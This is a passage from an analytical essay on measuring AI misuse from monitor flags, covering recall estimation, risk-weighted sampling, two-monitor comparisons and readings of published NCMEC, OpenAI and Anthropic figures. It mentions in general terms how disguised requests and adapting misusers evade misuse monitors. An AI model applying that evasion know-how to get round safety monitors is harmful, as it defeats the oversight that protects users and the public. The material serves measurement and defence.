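| Normal, adding two of each | 95% | 83% | 24 points |
| Koopman's interval for a ratio of proportions | 95% | 95% | 27 points |
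| Four Bayesian methods | 95% | 95% | 26 to 28 points |

The simple binomial interval does worst because it ignores the different sampling rates for retrieved and unretrieved documents. The normal approximation does badly when reviewers find few or no missed documents, because it then treats the missed count as almost certain. For one team in the competition, whose estimated recall was 78%, the normal approximation gave an interval from 49% to an impossible 107%.

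Adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures works well in a staged test, as Anglin found, but works badly for samples of live traffic. If reviewers find one missed case in 5,000 conversations, adding two imaginary ones triples the estimate of missed misuse and makes the recall estimate far too low.

Webber recommends a Bayesian method that starts from a weak prior for the number of relevant documents in each group and updates it with the sample. The method then draws 40,000 pairs of plausible counts, calculates recall for each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the competition team above, the interval was 45% to 93%. It is about 69% to 89% for the monitor with 80% recall and ten missed cases found, and about 16% to 26% for the one with 20% recall.

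An estimate of recall can be biased even when its interval is good. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieved 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, for a recall of 25%. When 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents were sampled, the estimate averaged 31%. He also found that using about 80% of the reviews for unretrieved documents gave nearly the narrowest recall intervals in most cases. A company whose monitor raises only a few hundred flags can read them all and use its remaining reviews for unflagged traffic. Even the rarest material in Webber's legal simulations was 30 times as common as misuse at one in 10,000, so the company should simulate its own case before relying on his coverage figures.

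### Reading the riskiest conversations more often

Reviewers find more misuse per hour if they sample suspicious conversations more often than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this with images and videos. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views times a risk score from an existing safety model. A small constant added to the score gives even the least suspicious items some chance of selection. The final estimate weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item with ten times the usual chance counts a tenth as much.

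In three policy areas, sampling by risk score as well as views found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. The extra violations narrow the interval less than they would if they came from more labels, because the violations no longer count equally. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power brought the share to 20%, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself did, because the few violations with low scores then counted so heavily that they dominated the estimate.

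The gain from using the score to choose which conversations to review depends on how well it picks out the misuse that the monitor misses. Suppose the riskiest 1% of unflagged conversations contain half of the missed cases. With the best division of reviews between that 1% and the rest, 300,000 reviews give the same precision as 500,000 random ones. If the riskiest 1% contain 90% of the missed cases, about 84,000 reviews are enough. Even then, 77% of the reviews should go to the other 99% of conversations, because each case found there represents many others. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) suggests this division, called Neyman allocation, as one of two sampling strategies for use with an existing classifier.

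The monitor's own score may be a poor guide, since successfully disguised misuse gets a low score. A score from a different kind of model is likely to help more. If the score goes out of date, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased. When Dobi and colleagues made their simulated score much worse at separating violations from other items, the interval widened by 63%, while the bias stayed below 0.3%.

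### Dividing labels between misuse and harmless cases

Some companies may correct raw flag counts for known error rates instead of reading every flag. They can use the allocation rule of Lee and colleagues to divide their labels between misuse and benign cases. The rule requires rough values for recall and the false-positive rate, so Lee and colleagues first label a small pilot set, for example ten cases of each kind. In their simulation of a judge with 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate, the rule gave shorter confidence intervals than an equal split of the same 200 labels.

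A pilot of ten harmless cases is far too small for a misuse monitor. If the true false-positive rate is 0.05%, the monitor will almost certainly flag none of the ten, and the method's small-sample adjustment will raise the estimated rate to 8.3%. If the monitor catches eight of the ten misuse cases, the rule then gives a ratio of about 1,000 harmless conversations per case of misuse, whereas the best ratio when one conversation in 10,000 is misuse is about 560.

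The same paper gives the condition under which correcting an automatic judge's results is more precise than using the human labels alone as a random sample. None of the seven language models that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, met this condition. For misuse at one in 10,000 and a recall of 80%, it requires a false-positive rate below about 0.005%, a tenth of the rate above. A company whose monitor has a higher false-positive rate should read the flagged events and a sample of the unflagged traffic.

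### Comparing two monitors

A second monitor offers a much cheaper estimate. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. This is called capture-recapture, and for two monitors A and B the estimate is

s = n_A × n_B / n_AB

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of cases that each monitor catches and n_AB is the number that both catch. If each catches 240 cases and they have 144 in common, the estimate is 400 cases, and each has a recall of 60%. No one needs to read any unflagged traffic.

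The formula is right only if the second monitor is equally likely to catch a case whether or not the first one did. Webber calls this assumption unrealistic for search systems, and the wide differences in recall between attack families make it unrealistic for monitors too. Suppose half of the 400 cases are openly harmful and half are disguised, and both monitors catch 90% of the open cases and 30% of the disguised ones. Each still catches 240 cases, but they now have 180 in common. The formula gives 320 cases and a recall of 75%, but the true recall is 60%. The estimate also leaves out any kind of attack that neither monitor can catch.

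The formula can also underestimate recall. If monitor A catches 90% of open cases and 30% of disguised ones, and monitor B does the reverse, they have only 108 cases in common. The formula then gives 533 cases and a recall of 45%.

Applying the formula separately to open and disguised cases correctly gives 200 of each, but this works only if reviewers can sort the cases into groups within which the monitors' errors are independent. A company can also use the second monitor without that assumption. When the two monitors have 180 cases in common, B catches 60 that A missed, so A's recall is at most 240/300, or 80%. The company can then estimate how many cases both monitors missed by sampling the conversations that neither flagged. The organisers of the legal search competition did much the same when they grouped documents by which teams had retrieved them and sampled each group separately.

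### Whether error rates carry over to new traffic

All of these methods are too expensive to repeat every week, so a company will want to reuse its recall estimate. Lee and colleagues say that their correction stays unbiased when the new data differ from the calibration data. In their simulation, half of the answers in the new data were correct, while the share in the calibration data ranged from 25% to 75%. Their method stayed accurate, but several others didn't. *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this, showing that corrections based on fixed error rates become biased when the kinds of content change. In its simulation, the bias grew with the size of the change.

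The two results don't contradict each other, because they assume that different things stay the same:

- Lee and colleagues assume that the chance of a flag, given that a conversation is misuse, stays the same. Only the amount of misuse changes.
- Linder and colleagues assume that the chance of misuse, given the content of a conversation, stays the same. The mix of content changes, which statisticians call covariate shift.

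Wu and Resnick link these assumptions to how labels arise. A buyer forms an opinion of a product before writing a review, so the label comes before the text. The order is reversed when other shoppers read the review and decide whether it is helpful. Misuse fits both descriptions. Someone who wants malware has that goal before typing a prompt, but a reviewer who applies a written policy assigns the label based on the text.

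Linder and colleagues' remedy is multicalibration. A score is calibrated if, for example, 3% of the conversations with a score of 0.03 are misuse. As *calibration for everyone and every decision maybe* (2024) explains, a multicalibrated score is calibrated, within a small tolerance, in every group in a chosen collection. The groups could be languages, topics or lengths of conversation, and they can overlap. A company estimates total misuse by adding up the scores of all conversations. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) includes a theorem on how multicalibration carries over to a different mix of content.

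Multicalibration substantially reduced bias in tests on employment across US states and on political texts from four countries. Linder and colleagues add that the calibration data should cover the main ways new populations may differ.

An example shows what each assumption means for a rise in flags. A company has a million conversations a month, half of them in English. There are 100 cases of misuse in English and 100 in other languages. The monitor catches 80 of the English cases and 20 of the others, and reviewers remove all false flags. The company tries three ways of estimating total misuse in the next month:

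- It divides all correct flags by the overall recall of 50%.
- It divides the correct flags in each language group by that group's recall.
- It adds to the correct flags the number of missed cases it would expect if the share of misuse among unflagged conversations stayed the same in each group. This is a very simple version of the calibration approach.

All three methods give 200 cases in the first month. The table shows what they give in the second month after three different changes.

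| What changed | True misuse | Overall recall | Recall by language | Fixed misuse rates by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English falls to 20% of traffic | 200 | 128 | 200 | 200 |
| Misuse in other languages doubles | 300 | 240 | 300 | 220 |
| A new disguise halves recall in other languages | 200 | 180 | 150 | 190 |

Overall recall fails in every row. Recall by language works until attackers change their methods. Fixed misuse rates hold up better against the new disguise, but they make a real rise of 50% look like 10%, because they assume that the misuse the monitor misses hasn't grown. Wu and Resnick describe this pattern more generally, in that assuming a stable link between score and label dampens changes, while assuming stable error rates amplifies them. A real multicalibrated model would use many more features and might pick up more of the rise. Still, a company shouldn't rely on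 fixed misuse rates to test whether misuse rose, because the method assumes that most of it didn't.

Lee and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail if length, style or type of prompt affects the judge. They suggest correcting each group separately, as in the fourth column of the table.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested how well a judge's error rates carry over from one graded model to another. Language-model judges graded the exam answers of two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. He measured each judge's quality as recall minus the false-positive rate. For biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, a difference too large to be explained by chance. For mathematics, its scores were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52. Using one set of error rates for both models could reverse a comparison, making the better model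 appear worse with high apparent confidence.

For a monitor with few false alarms, this measure of quality is almost the same as recall. A change from 0.09 to 0.38 would then quadruple the correct flags even if misuse stayed the same. Fiedler recommends estimating the measure separately for each population before sharing error rates between them. Finding no significant difference isn't enough to justify sharing them, since a small sample could easily miss a real difference.

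Reuse works better when the company keeps its calibration up to date. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Pinterest system, which sorts items into bins by score. It uses recent labels to estimate the share of each bin that belongs to a category, such as recipes, and applies these shares to hundreds of experimental groups of users. In about 300 checks, its 95% interval contained a separate estimate from fresh labels 92% of the time, which is a good result because the separate estimates had sampling errors of their own.

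Changes were harder to measure than levels. In an experiment that filtered out high-scoring items in two categories, fresh labels showed falls of 0.70 and 0.31 percentage points. The reused calibration gave falls of 1.03 and 0.49 points, about 50% larger.

### A survey in which false positives decided the result

In April 2020, researchers at Stanford tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the coronavirus, and 50 of them (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for the test's errors and for differences between the volunteers and the county's population, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. But the test had given positive results for 2 of 401 samples known to be negative, which puts the 95% interval for its false-positive rate at 0.14% to 1.8%. Because the upper end of that interval is above 1.5%, all 50 positives could have been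 false.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the survey treating both of the test's error rates as unknown, and found that the data were compatible with almost no infections. The test had detected 103 of 122 known infections, a recall of 84%. Under the Rogan–Gladen variance formula, about 72% of the variance in the corrected share comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, 27% from counting noise, and only 1% from uncertainty about recall.

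The Stanford researchers later collected more validation data, with 16 false positives in 3,324 negative samples from 13 studies. If the test's false-positive rate in Santa Clara was close to that average of 0.5%, most of the 50 positives were real. But the rate varied between studies, from none of 1,102 samples in one to 4 of 150 in another. Gelman and Carpenter therefore also used a model in which error rates differ from study to study. Pooling the samples would have given a narrow interval, but only by assuming that the test's false-positive rate in Santa Clara matched the average elsewhere.

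AI researchers now use similarly small validation sets. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. It wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs known to be different, and the researchers used this 3.2% false-match rate to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. When the model matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs, they set the corrected share of matches to zero. But with only 94 pairs in the sample, the true false-match rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

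### Errors in the reference labels

Reviewers of unflagged traffic also make mistakes, and their false alarms distort the recall estimate more than the cases they overlook. Suppose 500,000 unflagged conversations contain ten missed cases, as in the example with 80% recall. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 10,000 as misuse, they report 60 missed cases instead of ten, and estimated recall falls from 80% to 40%. If they instead overlook two of the ten, the estimate rises only to 83%.

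False alarms are also easier to correct than misses, because a more careful reviewer only has to reread the 60 marked conversations. This makes it practical to have a language model do the first reading. Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day. A model with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mark about 510 of the 500,000 conversations, few enough for people to check. But the model may miss the same disguised attacks as the monitor. If it found only two of the ten attacks the monitor missed, estimated recall would be 95%.

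Dobi and colleagues used expert-labelled test sets to measure how much labellers differ. In two policy areas, a majority vote of three human reviewers had a false-positive rate 1.9 and 1.3 percentage points lower than that of a single reviewer. Single reviewers therefore wrongly marked at least 1.9% and 1.3% of the harmless items, although test sets like these probably contain more borderline items than ordinary traffic. In the first policy area, the recall of individual language models ranged from 14 points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above it. A company that changed its labelling model could therefore see a large change in the amount of misuse it finds, even if the traffic and the monitor stayed the same.

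Reviewers sometimes disagree about what belongs in a category. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) used a language model to sort Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency by purpose, and corrected the model's results against human labels. The model labelled 23.3% of posts as educational. The corrected figure was 19.5% with the agreed reference labels, 12.7% with one annotator's labels and 24.0% with the other's. A confidence interval based on any one set of labels does not account for this disagreement.

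A constant labelling error partly cancels when a company compares two months, but an error introduced by a change of reviewers or guidelines doesn't. When its figures move sharply, Pinterest relabels the same items and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to experts before it accepts the change as real. A company comparing two months of unflagged traffic can also mix the two samples and have the same reviewers read them without knowing which month each conversation came from.

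## What published counts of misuse can show

Several companies and public bodies publish counts of AI misuse, but those discussed here don't publish the recall behind them. Without it, nobody can calculate the significance of a rise in true misuse. Readers can still calculate the break-even recall ratio, which is the later count divided by the earlier one if nearly all the counted cases are genuine and traffic stayed the same.

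The recall of a published count depends on more than the monitor, because a case of misuse is counted only if someone detects it, reports it and files it under the right heading. If each of these steps became twice as likely, the count would rise eightfold even if misuse stayed the same.

### AI-related reports to the CyberTipline

US companies must report the child sexual abuse material they find to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The break-even ratio for 2025 is 22.

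Amazon AI Services submitted about 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and none of them described misuse of an AI model. Amazon had scanned images and videos from the public web before training its models on them, and reported everything that seemed to match a known abuse image. After human review, it confirmed 4,376 of the reports and retracted the other 1,093,671 (99.60%) as false matches.

In July 2025, the *New York Times* reported a flood of AI-generated images, citing NCMEC's figure of 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Bloomberg reporters discovered in January 2026 that none of Amazon's reports involved AI-generated images, and that Amazon had deliberately set a loose threshold for matches. Pfefferkorn partly blames the reporting form, which has a single box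 labelled "Generative AI". Companies tick it for new AI-made images, for text prompts that ask for such images, and for old images that turn up in training data.

Amazon's total across all its services rose by a factor of 17, from 64,195 reports in 2024 (The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, 2026) to 1,120,171 in 2025. Retractions after the review reduced the 2025 total to 26,500. If nearly all the 2024 reports were correct, the number of genuine cases fell by 59%.

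Without the submissions from Amazon AI Services, about 400,000 AI-related reports remain for 2025. The matching figure for 2024 is uncertain because Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports that year, according to Pfefferkorn, and some or all of them may be among the 67,000. The break-even ratio is therefore between 6 and 11.

Many of the remaining reports are also hard to interpret. NCMEC could not determine AI's role in more than 200,000 of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 others in which offenders possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

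NCMEC's data set an upper limit on one part of recall, the share of AI-generated files that companies label as such. Companies have been able to mark individual files as AI-generated since October 2023. By the end of 2025 they had marked just over 11,000, while NCMEC staff had identified more than 158,000 over the same three years. If the staff were right, companies had labelled no more than about 7% of the AI-generated files. Complete labelling would multiply the number of labelled files by about 14 without any additional misuse. That increase is as large as the rise in AI-related reports from 2023 to 2024, and companies couldn't mark files this way for most of 2023.

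A change in the law can have an equally large effect. In 2024, the US REPORT Act began requiring platforms to report child sex trafficking. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives 8,480 such reports from platforms in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, a 12.5-fold rise that it attributes to the law.

Reporting changes can also lower a count. Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* says that NCMEC attributed a drop in total reports in 2024 to platforms starting to bundle related reports and to Meta adopting end-to-end encryption, which prevents a company from reading its users' messages. The AI-related total could fall by a million in 2026 just because Amazon has since tightened its matching.

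### Child-safety reports from OpenAI

OpenAI's reports come from its own platforms, so they are closer to a count of misuse. The 2024 figures below come from Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, the 2025 figures from OpenAI, and the 2026 figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| First half of | Reports | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
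| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

From 2024 to 2025, the break-even ratio is 79 for reports but only 23 for pieces of content. The average report covered 3.4 pieces of content in 2024 and about one in 2025, so part of the rise in reports came from dividing content among more reports. OpenAI also says it may report the same user or image several times, and that it counts follow-up information on serious cases as a further report.

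From 2025 to 2026, both counts rose by a factor of about 1.7. This rise is too large to attribute to chance, since it is more than 100 standard errors if reports are independent and about 11 even if they come in groups of 100. But if OpenAI's recall typically drifts by more than about 26% from year to year, which OpenAI doesn't publish, the significance of a rise in misuse falls below 2 standard errors. The 2026 figures may also include reports about the video app Sora, which OpenAI released in September 2025.

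### Anthropic's banned accounts

Anthropic has published figures for four half-years. In the table, the last column counts material that Anthropic reported to NCMEC.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Sent to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 (4.2%) | 421 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 (2.9%) | 613 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 (3.3%) | 5,005 |
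| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 (10.6%) | 15,079 |

Anthropic's bans rose by a factor of 7.9 between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled, so the share of mistaken bans probably rose too, but mistakes can't explain much of the jump. If the share of all bans that were mistaken matched the share of appeals that succeeded in each period, correct bans would have risen from about 1.4 million to 10.2 million, and the break-even ratio would fall only to 7.3.

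Anthropic may have widened its grounds for bans. In its figures for the first half of 2025, it described bans as a response to violations of its usage policy. For the second half, it added violations of its terms of service and of its rules on supported countries. The later counts could therefore include people who used Claude for ordinary work from an unsupported country.

The number of banned accounts is also a poor measure of how many people misuse a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes companies that resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and such networks replace each banned account with a new one. If Anthropic found these accounts twice as fast, it might ban twice as many, even if the number of people behind them stayed the same.

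The reports to NCMEC are easier to interpret because Anthropic now lists them by detector. Until mid-2025 it described only hash matching, which compares an upload with digital fingerprints of known images. It later added a classifier that can recognise new images. In the first half of 2026, hash matching produced 12,614 reports and the classifier 2,018. The hash matches alone were about 21 times the total for the first half of 2025, so the new classifier can't explain most of the rise. Anthropic may still have scanned more uploads or used a longer list of fingerprints. It also switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports.

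### AI incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, including accidents and discrimination as well as misuse. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The break-even ratio for this rise is 1.55, and its significance would be 5.3 if incidents were independent.

Volunteers and editors compile the AI Incident Database largely from news reports. An incident usually appears only if a journalist covers it, someone submits the story and an editor accepts it. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, told TIME that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that the editors have also revised their guidelines over the years. They also keep adding incidents to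 past years, so Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that its copy of the counts may be out of date.

The OECD's collection of AI incidents gives a rough idea of how many the AI Incident Database misses. The OECD uses an automated system to find incidents in news reports in many languages. Stanford HAI puts the OECD's recent six-month average at 326 incidents a month, or about 3,900 a year. The AI Incident Database's 362 would be 9% of that. The OECD's definition is broader and nobody checks each entry by hand, so the database's true recall may well be higher than 9%. But if 9% is right for 2025, a rise in recall from about 6% in 2024 would be enough to explain the database's whole increase.

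OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) compares themes by their share of coverage instead of their counts. If journalists write more about AI in general, the change cancels out of these shares, just as constant recall cancels out of a ratio. But the shares would still change if journalists shifted their attention from privacy to child safety.

### How much recall would have had to change

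The table compares the series, and its last column is 100% divided by the break-even ratio. If earlier recall was above that figure, better detection can't fully explain the rise.

| Series | Periods | Break-even ratio | Limit on earlier recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC, all AI-related reports | 2024 to 2025 | 22 | 4.5% |
| NCMEC, without Amazon AI Services | 2024 to 2025 | 6 to 11 | 9% to 17% |
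| OpenAI, pieces of content | First half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | 23 | 4.4% |
| OpenAI, pieces of content | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 1.7 | 59% |
| Anthropic, banned accounts | Second half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 7.9 | 13% |
| AI Incident Database | 2024 to 2025 | 1.55 | 64% |

For the largest rises, a change in what is counted is often a more likely explanation than a better monitor, because a company that keeps the same monitor is unlikely to improve its recall by a factor of 8 or 20 in a year. A rise that large still doesn't prove that misuse increased. The first row has one of the highest ratios in the table, and most of that rise came from false matches in training data.

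Growth in use could partly explain any of these rises. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing the trend in harm with the trend in exposure, meaning how many people use or encounter the technology. If harm grows faster than exposure, harm per exposure is rising. Under the framework, the question is unclassifiable if either trend is unknown. This applies to Anthropic's bans, since Anthropic doesn't publish the number of accounts alongside them.

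### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

Doctors in South Korea faced a similar question about thyroid cancer, which Ahn, Kim and Welch described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014. After the government began a national screening programme for other cancers in 1999, many clinics offered an ultrasound scan of the thyroid as a cheap extra. By 2011, the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses was 15 times its 1993 level. More than 40,000 people were diagnosed that year, yet deaths from the disease stayed at roughly 300 to 400 a year.

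Detection would have had to improve 15-fold to explain the rise. That was possible because so many thyroid cancers go unnoticed. Autopsies often find small ones in people who died of something else. In 2014, a group of Korean doctors publicly advised against the scans, and the number of thyroid operations fell by about a third within a year.

Death counts could distinguish between the two explanations because doctors record deaths whether or not anyone scanned the patient's thyroid. If dangerous cancers had become 15 times as common, deaths should eventually have risen steeply, unless treatment improved just fast enough to cancel the rise. A flat death count doesn't rule out an increase in tumours too mild to kill anyone, but that would matter much less.

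To apply the same reasoning, an AI company needs an outcome that can be observed without its monitor, such as fraud losses that victims report to their banks. The share of misuse that leads to this outcome must also stay roughly constant, and the cases must be numerous enough. Suppose misuse rises from 400 to 640 cases and one in 20 leads to a complaint from a victim. Complaints then rise from 20 to 32 on average, which has a significance of only about 1.7. To detect a 60% rise with a significance of 2, the company would need about 30 complaints in the first month.

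For AI-generated abuse images, the outcomes that could be counted include victims and images on the open web. NCMEC knows of more than 275 victims from 2024 and 2025, but it gives one figure for both years, so the figure can't show a trend. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, identified 4,512 in all of 2025 and 6,310 in the first half of 2026. This count doesn't depend on any AI company's monitor, so it is useful as a second source. But it does depend on how hard the charity looks and how well its analysts recognise AI-generated images, so it is weaker evidence than the count of deaths was in South Korea.

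### Running both monitors on the same traffic

A company can separate a change in its monitor from a change in its traffic more directly by storing a random sample of conversations from both periods, including ones the monitor didn't flag, and running the old and new monitors on all of them. Suppose correct flags rose from 200 to 320 after a monitor update, and the company had stored every conversation. It might find these numbers of correct flags:

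| | First month's traffic | Second month's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 200 | 250 |
| New monitor | 256 | 320 |

Each monitor flags 25% more events in the second month's traffic than in the first month's, and the new monitor flags 28% more than the old one in either month. The published rise of 60% combines both increases (1.25 × 1.28 = 1.60) because it compares the old monitor's count for the first month with the new monitor's count for the second. That rise has a significance of 5.2, but the 25% rise in events that the old monitor would have flagged has a significance of only 2.4.

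The two monitors won't always agree. If the new monitor had found 300 cases in the first month's traffic, its count would have risen by only 7%, compared with 25% for the old one. That would mean either that the mix of attacks had shifted towards those the old monitor catches well or that the difference was due to chance. The company should publish both figures, because neither monitor shows what happened to the attacks that both miss.

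There are some practical difficulties:

- Privacy rules may require the company to delete conversations before it builds the new monitor. It then has to run both monitors side by side for a while after the update.
- A monitor that reads the main model's internal activity needs that activity as well as the text. The company has to store it or keep the old main model so that it can recreate it.
- A smaller sample gives a less certain answer. With a tenth of the traffic, the old monitor would find about 20 and 25 cases, and the significance would fall from 2.4 to 0.7.
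- The monitor affects the traffic it reads. If the new one blocks an attack at the first message, the later messages never appear in the stored conversation. The old monitor might have caught one of those, so its recall looks lower than it was.

The company can also keep running the old monitor on a sample of live traffic as a fixed reference. It has to freeze the threshold, the instructions and the underlying model, and keep the same review rules. As attackers learn to avoid the old monitor, its recall is likely to fall, and its trend will then understate any rise in misuse. When the old monitor misses too much misuse, the company can introduce a new reference, run both for a few months and use the overlap to link the two series. Statistical agencies do this with price indices when they replace the goods in the basket.

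### Reporting a range

If a company can say only that recall lies between two limits, it can report the range of rises in misuse that those limits allow. To get the lowest rise, it takes the ratio of correct flags in the second period to those in the first, multiplies it by the lowest recall for the first period, and divides by the highest recall for the second. To get the highest rise, it uses the highest recall for the first period and the lowest for the second.

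If correct flags rose by a factor of 1.6 and recall was between 50% and 70% in both months, misuse rose by a factor of between 1.14 and 2.24, leaving aside chance variation. If recall could have been as low as 40%, the range is 0.91 to 2.80, so misuse may have fallen slightly. When the limits on recall are the same in both periods, the whole range is above 1 only if the highest possible recall divided by the lowest is smaller than the ratio of correct flags.

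Chance widens the range further. With 200 and 320 correct flags, a 95% allowance for counting noise divides the lower end by 1.19 and multiplies the upper end by 1.19. The first range then becomes 0.96 to 2.67, which includes 1 (no change), so even recall limits of 50% and 70% don't quite establish a rise.

With this method, fairly weak assumptions are enough to show a rise in OpenAI's figures. If recall was between 60% and 90% in the first halves of both 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI counted in the same way, reportable content rose by a factor of between 1.13 and 2.54. Chance hardly matters with counts this large. Anthropic's bans would imply a rise even if recall could have been anywhere between 12% and 90% in each period, as long as the grounds for a ban didn't change. Narrower limits on recall would therefore add little to Anthropic's figures, much less than a breakdown of bans by reason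 would.

### Misusers who adapt

People who are caught misusing AI models can respond by rephrasing their requests, spreading their activity over more accounts or moving to a service with weaker monitoring. Recall may therefore fall as misuse rises. If misuse rises from 400 cases one month to 600 the next while recall falls from 60% to 40%, the monitor catches 240 cases in both months. If recall falls to 30% instead, the monitor catches 180 cases in the second month, a quarter fewer than in the first, even though misuse has risen by half.

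Recall can also fall when nobody changes their methods, because bans remove careless misusers first. Suppose 400 misusers each make one attempt a month. Half are careless, and the monitor catches 90% of them. The other half are careful, and it catches 10% of them. In the first month it catches 200 people, a recall of 50%. If the company bans them all and nobody replaces them, 20 careless and 180 careful misusers remain. The next month the monitor catches 36 people, a recall of 18%. The number of flags has then fallen by 82%, although misuse has fallen by only 50%.

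A flat or falling count is therefore not evidence of safety. Anthropic's bans fell by 37% from the second half of 2024 to the first half of 2025. If its monitor's recall had fallen from 60% to 38% over that period, misuse wouldn't have fallen. The 2024 drop in CyberTipline reports is a clearer case, because encryption kept Meta from seeing many messages, which lowers the count regardless of what people send.

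Staged tests on old attacks won't reveal this problem, so a company needs to check unflagged traffic, or outcomes outside its own systems, before it concludes from a falling count that misuse has fallen.

### The case for raw counts

Someone who runs a monitor may reasonably object that uncorrected counts are more useful than this suggests. Reviewers have to read every flag, true or false, so the uncorrected count determines how many reviewers the company needs. It is also available immediately, while a good recall estimate may take weeks.

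A sudden rise in flags deserves investigation whatever its cause, because the company will want to know about a faulty update or a threshold changed by mistake as well as a new wave of misuse. The ordinary significance of the rise, with an allowance for flags that arrive in bunches, is the right statistic for deciding when to investigate. Amazon's reports prompted this kind of alarm. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called their volume an outlier and said it raised questions about where the data came from. An alarm only helps if someone follows it up, and in this case the answer took months to reach the public.

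Confirmed counts also set a minimum for the amount of misuse. If reviewers have upheld 320 flags, at least 320 cases took place, however poor the monitor's recall. For the most serious kinds of misuse, a few confirmed cases may justify action, in which case a recall estimate would add little to the decision.

A published count gives a minimum for actual misuse only if the cases it counts are distinct and verified. OpenAI's count of content can include the same image several times. NCMEC found that only 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the 26.3 million videos that companies sent to the CyberTipline in 2025 were unique.

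A known minimum for recall is occasionally enough to prove a rise. Suppose a company upheld 200 flags in the first month and knows that recall was at least 65%. There were at most about 308 cases that month. If reviewers confirm 320 distinct cases in the second month, misuse rose, whatever the second month's recall was. A difference of 12 cases could be due to chance, so the company would want a larger one before concluding that the underlying rate had changed.
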